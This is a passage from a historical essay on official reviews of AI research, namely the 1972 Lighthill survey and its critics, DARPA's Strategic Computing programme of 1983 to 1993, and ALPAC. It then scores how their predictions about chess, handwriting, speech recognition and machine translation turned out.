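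Sutherland called this part of the argument obscure and "almost an act of faith". Nobody could know yet how far good heuristics would go with a very large store of knowledge. Sutherland seems right. Arithmetic shows that a program cannot try everything, but not that every program will depend on people for its heuristics. To conclude that, Lighthill needed a reason to think that a program could not learn for itself what to ignore. He reported that existing learning methods worked only on very small problems, which is evidence about the methods of 1972.

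Sutherland and Lighthill disagreed less than they seemed to. Sutherland admitted that no solution was in sight for making a program create its own heuristics, but he regarded this as an open research problem on which progress was speeding up. Lighthill endorsed what he said was the general conclusion of people who had studied the work, that programs that could learn and organise a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century. Neither had measurements that could settle the matter, such as how much more work a program needed each time its store of knowledge doubled.

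### A bridge or a subject of its own

Lighthill's critics objected most strongly to his claim that category B was worthwhile only if it helped the other two. Sutherland proposed that B should stand for *basic research* into what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. Researchers in this category need not care whether a mechanism is the most efficient way to do a job, or whether any animal uses it. Sutherland argued that this work had produced most of the important new ideas, including programming languages for handling lists of symbols, which people in the other categories had then adopted.

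Michie preferred to call the field "intelligence theory", and in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) he described its scientific goal as a systematic theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur. He compared robots to wind tunnels, which are equipment for testing ideas in aerodynamics, the theory shared by aircraft design and the study of bird flight. He thought Lighthill was wrong to call robots a bridge between fields, just as it would be wrong to call the wind tunnel the bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight. Michie admitted that AI's equivalent of aerodynamics was still primitive, so his comparison describes what the field hoped to become.

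McCarthy thought Lighthill had left out AI's main scientific activity. In his view, the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on who is solving it. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so researchers can study looking ahead without studying brains or products.

Needham was unimpressed by claims that AI research had produced useful by-products. He thought AI researchers had packaged many programming ideas attractively but had not invented all of them. Sutherland had credited AI with the recent insight that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it considers the meaning. Needham had met the idea sixteen years earlier, in work on language and computers, and it was not new then. He joked that the only activity left between studying people and building useful machines was making machines do "complicated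 and useless things". Even so, he warned the council against adopting a policy for or against AI as a whole, because the label covered too many different activities.

Longuet-Higgins only partly agreed with Lighthill, though Bushell places him firmly on Lighthill's side. He agreed that AI's main scientific value was in helping to explain human thought, and he coined the term *cognitive science* for the subjects it would enrich. But he thought Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. He also sympathised with Sutherland's redefinition of category B, because some problems recur in many kinds of thinking.

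Lighthill's categories made B harder to defend. He expected robots that did practical jobs to become part of automation, and robots that helped explain human behaviour to become part of brain research. Successful work would therefore tend to leave B, while the failures stayed. Jackson made a similar objection in *Reply to Lam* (1990) about *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's rules to problems such as diagnosis. Lighthill's scheme puts them in category A, so nobody can cite their success in defence of mainstream AI, even though the rules they use have very mixed origins.

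In June 1973 Lighthill defended his views against Gregory, McCarthy and Michie before an invited audience at the Royal Institution in London. The BBC filmed the debate and billed it under its motion, *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. In his notes, McCarthy thought it should be enough to show that there were real questions about the mechanisms of thought and that experiments could answer them, which was easier than proving that a general-purpose robot was possible. He planned to compare chess in AI to the fruit fly in genetics, and to ask whether Lighthill would do genetics on elephants.

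The two positions are compatible, since a general-purpose robot could be a very long way off while experiments on small problems were still worth funding. McCarthy's notes also list what he considered legitimate complaints about AI, including that too many researchers were satisfied with making a computer do something new and did not design the experiment to reveal anything about how intelligence works. In his review he called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. This criticism was more useful than Lighthill's to a council choosing between grant applications, because the council could use it to tell good work from bad within category B.

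### Winograd's program

Lighthill addressed the best evidence against his view, Terry Winograd's PhD thesis at MIT. The thesis described a program that conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table. The program carried out instructions to stack the blocks, queried instructions that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about where the blocks were and had been. Lighthill reported that it had made some researchers optimistic again who would otherwise have shared his disappointment, and he added a postscript to explain why he was still disappointed.

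Lighthill warmly praised Winograd's thesis and acknowledged that the program could properly be described as a robot, which made it a success for category B by his own definition. But he was cautious because Winograd had needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming just to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. Lighthill argued that the combinatorial explosion would severely hinder the same methods on a much wider subject.

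This was a sensible worry that an enthusiast could easily have missed, but he gave no figures for how the program slowed down as its world grew. Someone could have added more blocks, kinds of object and verbs, and recorded the computing time and programming effort at each stage. This would have shown whether the difficulty rose steeply or gently, at least over a modest range.

Lighthill remarked that "one swallow does not make a summer". Sutherland thought this particularly out of place because Winograd had combined ten years of other people's work in category B, including the programming languages LISP and PLANNER and a similar approach to grammar by William Woods. Sutherland also said that researchers had made considerable progress in the two years since. If he was right, Winograd's program was better evidence of a trend than Lighthill suggested.

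Lighthill also credited the program's main achievement to psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, which belonged to C rather than B. He called the thesis a triumph of human intelligence and wrote that his opinion of B "remains unmodified". Only a program that learned about a large new subject largely by itself would clearly have counted against his view, and nobody was close to building one. That was a fair test of general intelligence but a very severe test of whether a line of research was making progress.

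### A career in applied mathematics

Agar looks for the origin of this severity in Lighthill's earlier work. Lighthill had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aeronautical laboratory. In the early 1950s he had waited sixteen months to publish an important paper on the noise made by moving air so that he could rewrite it for engine designers. He told other mathematicians that a successful school of applied mathematics must stay in close contact with places that use its work.

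The survey applies the same principle to AI. Lighthill predicted that automation would advance fastest where researchers learned the technology and economics of a practical problem, and he approved of a £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly. Category B had no users with practical problems of this kind. If Agar is right, Lighthill would have been suspicious of Category B even with better results, and would have seen breaking up the field as a way to help its parts.

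Sutherland disputed the principle itself, arguing that close contact with users can steer researchers away from the questions that category B existed to study. For example, an engineer who has to land an aircraft should choose the cheapest reliable method, which is a fairly simple system for following a radio beam. The engineer will then learn nothing about intelligence and have no time to develop general tools.

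Edinburgh's work was also closer to practical use than the category suggests. In 1969 Michie and Howe had set up a company to sell POP-2, a programming language designed for AI research. The company stopped trading because its development costs outran demand, but Howe writes that British industry and universities used its systems for a decade or more. Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew about this side of Michie's work.

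Lighthill may have been pessimistic about research generally. During the debate, he said that hydrodynamics, his own speciality, was also to some extent played out. McCarthy (1974) wrote to the BBC's producer that the editing had been fair, but regretted that the programme cut this remark and kept his own dig at it. He thought that scientists who knew more about physics than about AI could have used the remark to calibrate Lighthill's pessimism. One remark is weak evidence, but the idea is good, because readers can use a reviewer's judgment of a field they know to interpret the same reviewer's judgment of one they don't.

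### The council, Edinburgh and the money

The council's own panel on long-range computing research had been more favourable than Lighthill, recommending special encouragement for machine intelligence. The council published this recommendation in June 1972 in a review of computing science. Michie writes that the council had endorsed the review, whereas Flowers had commissioned Lighthill's survey personally and never referred it to the full council. The formal policy was therefore still to give machine intelligence more money.

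The panel's reasoning was not strong either. Longuet-Higgins pointed out that the panel had grouped several unrelated topics under "machine intelligence" only because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought. By that standard, he wrote, analytical chemistry would also count as machine intelligence. The panel's members were also computer professionals, with their own interest in seeing computing research grow.

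By 1973 Edinburgh's robot, Freddy, could assemble objects from a heap of parts. According to Michie, the project was cancelled in February 1973, two months before the council published Lighthill's survey and the replies to it. In May, eleven researchers in the United States, led by Nils Nilsson, wrote to Flowers in protest.

Sutherland's reply had also given council members who accepted his case for the value of AI a reason to vote against a large programme. He wanted basic AI to have a future in Britain, but he thought that much of the British work was about seven years behind the best American laboratories and that there were too few first-class researchers to justify spending £1 million at once. He recommended sending young scientists to the United States, buying a suitable American computer and supporting any really capable individual for five to seven years. Michie rejected his view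 of British research and cited a favourable assessment by Nilsson.

Michie later described a collapse of funding that drove trained researchers abroad, with the most gifted leaving first. He had lost his own project, so he was not a neutral witness. Howe, who stayed, described a similar loss of confidence. Neither gave grant totals from before and after the report, so the size of the fall in funding is hard to judge.

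Lighthill did not recommend any particular cuts either. *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990), the article Michie was replying to, suggests how the report could still have had such an effect. Lam was a former civil servant who had sat on a government research board while also serving on a jury. He noticed that both groups were reluctant to form an opinion until someone expressed a strong one, and then organised their discussion around it. He thought that most of the people Lighthill influenced had never read the report, and that knowing it was unfavourable to AI was enough to tip decisions that might otherwise have gone either way.

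Quarrels at Edinburgh also contributed to the break-up of its AI school. The university's own committee consulted widely and, in 1974, recommended keeping AI research but replacing the school with a single small department. Michie received a separate unit, and Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex. Lighthill's report may have hastened these changes, but Howe attributes them to tensions that an earlier reorganisation had failed to settle.

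The new department continued some basic research, including work on automated reasoning, models of thinking and children's learning. David Warren developed Edinburgh's version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Howe writes that it strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government computing programme of the 1980s, and Lam believes that this programme was the main reason AI returned to favour in Britain. If both are right, research that survived at Edinburgh helped to restore British funding through its influence on Japan. Howe, however, gives more credit to the growing number of successful expert systems.

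In October 1982 Needham and Sir Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reported on British AI research. Agar records that they recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill had listed both men among his sources, and Needham had agreed with him in print in 1973, so Lighthill's old opponents were not the only ones calling for expansion.

Lighthill did not regret his report. In November 1982 he wrote to the council's chairman that the changes after it had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", and that Michie had moved to the sidelines. In a 1986 interview that Michie quotes, he described his purpose as "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists.

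By then the government was spending heavily on the field. The Alvey programme, which started in 1983, paid for companies and universities to work together on advanced information technology. Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), by one of the programme's evaluators, puts its size at £350 million, or about £940 million in 2018 money. Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. According to Michie, Alvey's officials were still so wary of Lighthill's verdict that they avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and funded "intelligent knowledge-based systems" instead. He thought the new name allowed for work on logic and planning but left little room for machine learning.

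## The reviews of the Strategic Computing programme, 1983 to 1993

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which helped to bring AI back into favour in Britain, also alarmed the US Congress. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, used that alarm to win money for a research programme conceived by Robert Kahn, the head of the agency's computing office. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* plan (1983) budgeted $50 million for fiscal year 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986. Its summary gives a five-year cost of $600 million, but a later chapter gives $500 million.

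The planners divided the work into layers. The lowest was infrastructure, such as networks and a service for making chips quickly. Above it came microelectronics, then new kinds of computer, and then AI functions such as vision, speech recognition and expert systems. At the top were three military demonstrations:

- The *autonomous land vehicle*, for the Army, would drive itself up to 50 kilometres across country on reconnaissance, at speeds of up to 60 km/h.
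- The *Pilot's Associate*, for the Air Force, would talk with a fighter pilot, monitor the aircraft and take over routine tasks.
- The *battle-management system*, for the Navy, would suggest what an enemy force intended, compare possible responses and prepare the orders.

The planners expected the demonstrations to "pull" the other layers forward. A vehicle that had to see would need better vision programs, and those would need faster computers. The planners knew that existing computers were much too slow. One university's experimental robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved down a corridor. They estimated that the land vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers could execute 30 to 40 million. Another passage gives the requirement as a trillion instructions a second.

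### Targets and results

DARPA also set dates for the AI functions. The table compares some of these dates with the results that Roland and Shiman describe. US fiscal years end in September.

| Function | Target and fiscal year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 1986: recognise simple terrain and crude objects | The land vehicle followed a road in 1985 and avoided obstacles in 1987 |
| Vision | 1992: carry out reconnaissance in a changing scene | No comprehensive vision system by early 1990 |
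| Speech, quiet conditions | 1988: sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, after adapting to the speaker | 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy in 1987 |
| Speech, severe noise | 1989: connected speech from any speaker, 200 words | Not achieved by autumn 1989 |
| Speech, large vocabulary | 1992: 10,000 words, any speaker, natural grammar | Around 1990, the programme's manager was aiming for 5,000 words by 1993 |
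| Written language | 1988: understand paragraphs of military intelligence | A program processed Navy reports of equipment failures in 1986 |

Roland and Shiman conclude that the work on speech and language met or exceeded the plan's goals. This seems too generous to the speech research, because one of its two intended uses was in a fighter cockpit and the programs could not yet cope with noise and stress. Roland and Shiman are more convincing when they call vision and expert systems the greatest disappointments. DARPA had wanted tools that developers could adapt to many tasks, but the expert systems that worked were mostly custom-made.

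The Navy got the most practical use out of the demonstrations. By 1987 the Pacific Fleet's headquarters had an expert system that monitored which ships were ready and helped to assign them. It did in 90 minutes what usually took the staff 15 hours. Two of the five expert systems planned for the headquarters were fully operational by the end of the decade. Lockheed's team gave an impressive demonstration of the Pilot's Associate in March 1988, but no such system had entered service by the end of the 1990s.

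### The land vehicle and its deadlines

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the land vehicle and tested it near Denver. In May 1985 it followed a road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration*, by the vehicle's engineers (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985), presented this as a step towards a longer-range design. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle drove across open country on a route it chose itself, avoiding gullies and bushes. That November it averaged 14 km/h on the road, 4 km/h more than DARPA required, and reached the required top speed of 20 km/h.

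McDermott had imagined the programme collapsing because its vehicles failed to drive. The vehicle did drive, although its schedule slipped in 1986, but DARPA still cancelled it. The day after the November demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers from the programme visited the site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called their work "too much demo-driven". He had a point, although his own university was developing a rival vehicle. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for vision researchers, but few of them wanted to use it. The test bed would have cost $3–4 million a year, and the Army showed little interest in the project. DARPA ended the project in April 1988.

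The vehicle was still far from reaching the 60 km/h and the general ability to understand a scene that the plan called for. If the project had continued and missed those goals, would the failure have discredited the approach or only the timetable?

A target date is a forecast of when a method will reach a certain level if the engineers get the money, people and equipment they have asked for. They may miss the date because the method cannot do the job, because they did not get what they needed, or because whoever chose the date was guessing. A miss is strong evidence against the method only if the engineers had the resources they needed and either their results had stopped improving or each new situation required another special fix.

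The dates for the land vehicle were partly guesses. Clinton Kelly, who organised the project, asked experienced vision researchers for a reasonable schedule, decided it was too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent" to their figures. They objected, and he settled on a timetable they still thought too difficult. Dates and specific applications also helped win support for the programme. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper was better than Kahn at winning support in Washington, partly because he was willing to name applications in advance, which Kahn considered futile.

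The engineers did not get the equipment they expected either. DARPA signed its main vision research contracts only after it had hired Martin Marietta, and signed three of them well into 1986. Martin Marietta therefore built the vehicle largely from components already on the market. The Warp, a parallel computer designed at Carnegie Mellon, arrived in the summer of 1987. DARPA had also added demonstrations, which left the engineers little time to try riskier methods.

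The vehicle's average speed on the road roughly quadrupled in the 30 months between the first demonstration and the last. If it had kept multiplying at that rate, it would have reached 60 km/h in mid-1990. This calculation is rough because the courses were not identical, but it gives no sign that the method had reached its limit.

The vision system's inconsistency was probably a bigger problem than speed. Its performance changed from one month to the next, and shadows, dirt on the road and low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac all caused errors. The University of Maryland's first road-following program had worked in the laboratory, but on the test track it sometimes computed a road that folded back under itself. The second program assumed that the road was flat. The third could handle hills but not curves. The fourth could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

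The fourth program's slowness might mean only that DARPA had set the date too early, since a faster computer would fix it. The need for four programs suggests a problem with the method itself. Researchers could have tested the two explanations by running the fourth program on a much faster machine. They would have needed only more time if it then found the road in any light, but a different vision method if shadows still caused errors.

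*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. This is plausible, but it could mean that the computers were too slow or that nobody had the right ideas. For the land vehicle, both were probably true. In 1991 Carnegie Mellon's researchers still held that no single perception system could handle every kind of road, and one of their later vehicles reached 62 miles an hour using neural networks, a technique Strategic Computing had discounted. The land vehicle's record is therefore fair evidence against the road-finding programs of the mid-1980s, but very weak evidence against self-driving vehicles.

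### Outside reviews and budget cuts

Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing does not support the common story that outside reviewers found that AI had failed and ended the programme. Outside bodies did examine parts of the programme, but they were asking other questions.

In 1983 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a panel under Joshua Lederberg, the president of Rockefeller University, to recommend how the military should use machine intelligence. The panel's task was largely based on the assumption that machine intelligence would exist. In 1984 a panel for the White House's science office endorsed DARPA's work on computer architecture. This second panel also thought it was hard to base a supercomputer's design on the needs of AI, and saw little sense in separating "AI machines" from scientific ones. Its chairman, Jack Schwartz, took over DARPA's computing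 office three years later.

One outside review did damage an AI project. In 1986 the Packard Commission, a presidential panel that wanted more usable products from defence research, recommended that DARPA do more to develop prototypes. The commission had not found fault with AI. Partly in response, and shortly after Lockheed's successful demonstration, DARPA told the Pilot's Associate teams to stop experimenting and produce something that could go into an existing aircraft. Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, thought the finished system was a failure, although officially it was an "unqualified success".

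In May 1993, the month before the programme ended, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported on its investigation of complaints that DARPA had favoured two makers of parallel computers, Intel and Thinking Machines. It accused the agency of "overemphasizing hardware" when the software was still too primitive to make such machines useful. By then DARPA had moved much of its effort from AI to fast computers, so the auditors were criticising the policy that had displaced AI.

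Congress never received a review of the whole programme. DARPA published no annual reports on it after 1988, and Congress never demanded an account of the $1 billion. The closest substitute is Roland and Shiman's book, which DARPA commissioned. Howard Frank, a later head of the computing office, withdrew support because he feared that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one. The historians never got full access to DARPA's records, but they found many documents in former employees' attics and garages.

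Congress cut the programme's funding for reasons that had little to do with AI's results. A law of December 1985 imposed automatic spending cuts to shrink the federal deficit. The administration had requested $142 million for Strategic Computing in fiscal year 1986, but the programme had about $104 million to spend. Funding for AI research fell only slightly, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and rose to $22.9 million the next year. Funding for computer architecture fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. The cuts probably hurt AI most by delaying the computers its programs needed.

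### Schwartz's case against AI

The cuts aimed specifically at AI came from managers inside DARPA. Schwartz compared the programme's founders to swimmers who choose a destination and struggle towards it against the current. He preferred to act like a surfer, looking for a technology that was already gathering force, such as parallel computing, and riding it.

His technical objection was close to Lighthill's. He thought existing AI methods did not scale from small problems to large ones, and that more money would not necessarily produce the ideas the field lacked. He pointed out that the Chinese emperors could pay for the best doctors and still lose their children to diseases nobody understood.

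The disappointing results with general-purpose expert systems support Schwartz's argument about scaling. Speech recognition is a counterexample, since its vocabulary had grown from 250 words to 1,000 in about a year without losing the speaker independence that made the task hard. Schwartz seems to have recognised this, because he increased the budget for speech even though Carnegie Mellon's presentation of its work did not impress him. He also gave more money to the university's self-driving vehicle and started funding neural networks and machine learning.

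The comparison with medicine is less convincing as a reason to cut research. Researchers need salaries and computers to look for new ideas, even though money cannot guarantee that they will find any. Schwartz cut applications, and also cut basic AI research from a planned $30.6 million to $21.8 million. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990.

Craig Fields, who became DARPA's director in 1989, at first pressed Schwartz to cut AI further. Robert Simpson, one of the AI programme managers, argued against this inside and outside the agency, and Fields eventually restored much of the money for basic AI research in the 1991 budget. Schwartz left in September 1989, and Barry Boehm took over the office that November. Boehm had also been sceptical of AI, but came to think it could produce good technology and reversed Schwartz's cuts. Leading AI researchers,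 who had a stake in the funding, had visited him to explain how much their field depended on DARPA.

Strategic Computing itself faded away. Stephen Squires, who managed its work on computer architecture, had grown more interested in building a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. A new federal initiative in high-performance computing offered him more money and a list of large scientific problems to solve. In 1991 DARPA split its computing office in two, giving Squires the hardware and Boehm the software and AI. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, with almost no public notice.

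DARPA's own managers therefore decided to cut back on AI, and they were also choosing what to fund instead. ALPAC and Lighthill published their reasoning, so critics could look for mistakes in it. Schwartz expressed his judgment mainly through budgets and visits to laboratories, which gave researchers much less reasoning to dispute. But a new manager could undo his decisions without having to discredit a famous report. American research on machine translation took more than a decade to recover from ALPAC, whereas Schwartz's cuts lasted about two years.

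### The defence of AI, and DART

Simpson compiled a list of more than 80 AI systems that were in use or in prototype. He argued that AI's impact was out of all proportion to its cost, and offered to fund the field for the next decade for the price of one bomber. The list was good evidence that AI had produced something useful, but it did not refute Schwartz's objection, because 80 systems for 80 separate tasks could have been built with methods that do not scale.

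The boldest claim for the programme, reported by Roland and Shiman, is that a military transport planning tool called DART contributed enough to the Gulf War to justify everything spent on AI under Strategic Computing. Transport planners have to find ships and aircraft, decide how to load them for quick unloading, choose routes and spot bottlenecks. Before DART, they did most of this by hand, and a large move could take weeks to plan. DART used expert systems to cut this to hours and could produce several alternative plans. In 1990 the military used it to move VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

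The claim could be true but is hard to check. AI research in the programme cost about $20 million a year in 1986 and 1987. If that was typical of the whole decade, DART would have had to be worth around $200 million, and more if the total includes the military demonstrations. Establishing its value would require estimating how much longer the move would have taken without DART and what the delay would have cost. Roland and Shiman offer no such estimate.

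Even if the claim is true, it is about the research's value. One very useful planning tool could repay the cost of many failed projects without bringing general machine intelligence any closer. Schwartz could not have considered DART, because Boehm chose to fund it after Schwartz had left. But DART does suggest that expert systems, whose budget Schwartz had cut by about two fifths, were already good enough for a large and urgent job.

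## How the reports' predictions turned out

Schwartz's objections to AI, as Roland and Shiman report them, had no dates. He thought the field lacked basic ideas, but he never said how long those ideas would take to arrive, so neither DART nor anything later could prove him wrong. Many claims in the three reviews have a similar gap. To score an old claim, a reader needs to know which ability it was about, the date by which the ability would or would not arrive, and how confident the author was.

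In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion whom Lighthill later listed among his sources, bet McCarthy and Michie that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1978 Levy played one of the best programs of the day and won. The bet specified a clear ability and date, and it showed which outcome each man thought more likely, though not how much more likely.

Lighthill's remark that recognising handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach" is much harder to score. He did not say whether he meant separate digits or joined-up writing, how many errors he would tolerate, or how long the difficulty would last. His survey, dated July 1972, has a section on the next twenty-five years, so July 1997 is a reasonable deadline for his claims about prospects, although he did not set that deadline for each claim. ALPAC (1966) did not name a year.

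The table gives the main claims, with Lighthill's wording from his survey in Lighthill and colleagues.

| Claim | Date in the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthill: handwritten characters "completely out of reach" | None | Wrong by 1997. A neural network read handwritten digits in 1989, and banks later used one on cheques |
| Lighthill: spending on ordinary speech recognition "wholly wasted" | None, since it judges past spending | Hard to score. General dictation software for continuous speech was on sale by July 1997 |
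| Lighthill: "Chess masters beat them easily" | 1972 | True then. Deep Blue beat the world champion in May 1997 |
| Lighthill: learning programs "not considered applicable to computer chess at present" | 1972 | True then. In 2017 AlphaZero taught itself chess and beat a leading conventional program |
| Lighthill: "unrealistic to expect" highly general learning systems with a large knowledge base | 2000 | Right |
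| Lighthill: "fission" of AI into separate fields | 1997 | Partly right |
| ALPAC: "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" | None | Right about general text for decades, wrong about weather forecasts by 1976 |
| ALPAC: sudden or quick success "very unlikely" | None | Right about general text |
| Schwartz: AI's methods do not scale and its basic ideas are missing | None | Fair about many expert systems, wrong about speech recognition |

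### Too few claims to measure calibration

Only two of these claims are forecasts with a date. Lighthill was right about one and partly right about the other. He also wrote in passing that the 1970s were "not the right decade" to start building teaching programs that converse in ordinary language about a whole subject. That forecast looks right too, since practical tutors of this kind arrived about half a century later.

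Three correct forecasts show very little about a reviewer's calibration. If "very unlikely" means a chance of one in twenty, a well-calibrated reviewer who uses the phrase will be right about 95 percent of the time. An overconfident reviewer whose "very unlikely" events happen three times in ten will still be right 70 percent of the time. One correct forecast therefore raises the odds that a reviewer is well calibrated by a factor of only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. Ten correct forecasts in a row would multiply the odds by about 21, while a single wrong one would cut them to a sixth.

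The calculation also assumes that the forecasts are independent, and Lighthill's were not. Programs that learned from examples eventually succeeded at handwriting, speech and translation, so one mistaken belief about learning could have made him wrong about all three. He also gave no probabilities, so whether he was wrong depends on what he meant by "completely out of reach". It was a bad mistake if he meant a one percent chance of success by 1997, but no mistake if he was only describing how things looked in 1972.

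Some of the scientists Lighthill was arguing against had told him that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. That did not happen, and on that question he was much closer to the truth than they were.

Lighthill was less reliable when he compared particular methods. He wrote that automatic analysis of cervical smears "now seems achievable" by conventional programming, but in the same part of the survey he put reading handwriting out of reach. In 1995, when machines were starting to read handwriting commercially, American regulators approved the first machines for rechecking smears, one of which used neural networks. These are only two examples, but they suggest that his confidence depended partly on whether he liked the method.

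### Old methods and new ones

If a machine later does what a reviewer doubted it could do, using the approach the reviewer examined, then the reviewer misjudged that approach. If it uses a new approach, the reviewer may have been right about the old one and wrong only to dismiss the goal.

Chess is the clearest case of a misjudged approach. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by essentially the method Lighthill had described, looking ahead and scoring positions with a formula. Special chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second, whereas Lighthill had expected little from faster computers. He correctly foresaw that manufacturers would keep paying for a spectacular win over a strong player, because it would help them sell computers. His remark that people had supplied the intelligence also fits Deep Blue fairly well, since its builders worked with grandmasters on the scoring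 formula, but it does not fit AlphaZero, which started with only the rules.

The idea that worked for handwriting was the neural network, which Lighthill knew about but had discussed as a model of the brain. In 1989, researchers at Bell Laboratories reported that a network trained on several thousand handwritten digits from US mail misread about 5 percent of digits outside its training set. Lighthill had even defended the theorists who were asking which kinds of network could classify things or generalise from examples, but he did not consider that such a network might read handwritten addresses. The method for training networks with several layers became widely known only in 1986. His pessimism was reasonable for the character-recognition programs of 1972.

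### Speech recognition

DARPA started a five-year speech programme in 1971, the year before Lighthill called such spending wasted. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a history of American computing research, puts the programme's budget at $3 million a year. Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a system that understood 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers proposed 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

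The advisers also set a limit of 10 percent on errors of meaning. Reddy reported in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met the targets in September 1976. It handled 1,011 words with 5 percent errors of meaning, and needed about a tenth of the computing the advisers had allowed for. Reddy called this one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget.

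Harpy's designers put the permitted sentences and the pronunciations of their words into one large network. To recognise a sentence, the program looked for the path that best matched the sound. At each step it kept only the best path and those that scored almost as well, a technique now called *beam search*. This prevented a combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities that Lighthill had treated as a general obstacle. Harpy achieved this about four years after his survey, on a useful but narrow task.

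Reddy was judging his own group's work, and others were less impressed. Nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, so researchers and DARPA managers argued about whether Harpy had met the targets. DARPA ended the programme without paying for the planned second phase. LIM (1993), a newsletter on the language industry, later described the programme's achievements as limited. It cited an analyst who observed that the most successful system had virtually no linguistic capabilities.

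That observation was correct, but it was a poor reason for dismissing the work, because later systems succeeded by relying even less on linguistics. In Dragon, another Carnegie Mellon system, James and Janet Baker treated speech as a statistical problem. They calculated how likely words were to follow one another and how well the sounds matched. In 1974 Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong, compared with 69 percent for the group's earlier system, but it was five to ten times slower. Harpy kept Dragon's single network and dropped its probabilities. Harpy was the obvious winner in 1976, but the probabilities turned out to be the more important idea.

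The Bakers moved to IBM, where their program took about an hour to decode one sentence, and founded their own company in 1982. By July 1997, twenty-five years after the date on Lighthill's survey, they had launched a dictation program for continuous speech with a 23,000-word vocabulary. IBM released a rival in August, and the two companies sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year. Machines still often made over ten times as many errors as people. But anyone who had taken "wholly wasted" as advice about future spending would have refused to fund the research programme that led to these products.

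### Translation after ALPAC

The Air Force replaced its old translation system with Systran in 1970, four years after ALPAC's report. This does not refute the committee, which had excluded any service in which people corrected the output. Canada's Météo system is a better test because it translated English weather forecasts into French automatically, around the clock. Hutchins's *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* dates its use to 1976.

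Météo, built at the University of Montreal, used rules to analyse an English sentence and convert its structure into French. Yngve's group at MIT had done similar work, which ALPAC knew well. The method succeeded because weather forecasts use few words and simple grammar. In a footnote, the committee had dismissed excellent machine translations of "simple or selected text" as "of no practical and limited theoretical significance". Météo proved the committee wrong about their practical significance. Xerox later took the idea further by restricting the vocabulary and grammar of its manuals, so that Systran's translations needed hardly any correction.

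The same Montreal group then tried to translate aviation manuals by machine but could not handle their long strings of nouns, and the project ended in 1981. So ALPAC was largely right about what grammatical rules could do for general text, but it set the wrong goal. It should have asked whether any agency had a large supply of very repetitive documents.

General translation improved mainly through statistics. Around 1989, researchers at IBM used the debates of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, to calculate how likely each word in one language was to correspond to particular words in the other. Their program used no grammatical rules. Almost half of the phrases it translated matched the official version, had the same meaning or were acceptable alternatives.

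The general idea of analysing text statistically was old. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, where the committee member David Hays worked, had done it with a large collection of Russian physics texts in the early years of the field. IBM had more computing power, a huge quantity of text paired with its translation, and techniques that had already worked for speech. Statistical methods dominated research after 2000, and neural networks began to replace them in the main public translation services around 2016. Today's language models produce translations of general scientific articles that readers can use without a human editor, which is what ALPAC meant by machine translation.

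When ALPAC's statement stopped being true depends on what counts as "useful" translation. It stopped being true for weather forecasts in 1976, and for people who wanted the gist of a foreign web page in the late 1990s, when free online translation appeared. For physicists who need to trust the details, it stopped being true much later. Yngve's forecast that automatic translation would come, but that nobody could say when, was the most accurate in the report but the least useful for setting a budget.

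In 1960, the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already gone further than ALPAC, arguing that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible in principle. His example was "The box was in the pen." A translator knows that "pen" must mean an enclosure, because a box does not fit inside a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel thought no program could know this without a vast encyclopedia. Language models now handle such sentences routinely, after training on more text than any encyclopedia contains. The task did require broad knowledge, as he said, but he was wrong to assume that no machine would ever have it.

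Translation also counts against part of Lighthill's forecast that AI would split up. By the late 1990s, many engineers who built systems for speech or pattern recognition did not consider themselves AI researchers, much as he had predicted. He also expected progress to come from detailed knowledge of each separate problem, but IBM's researchers built their translation system using a general method from speech recognition. Since then, neural networks have brought speech, vision and translation closer together again.

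### Driverless vehicles

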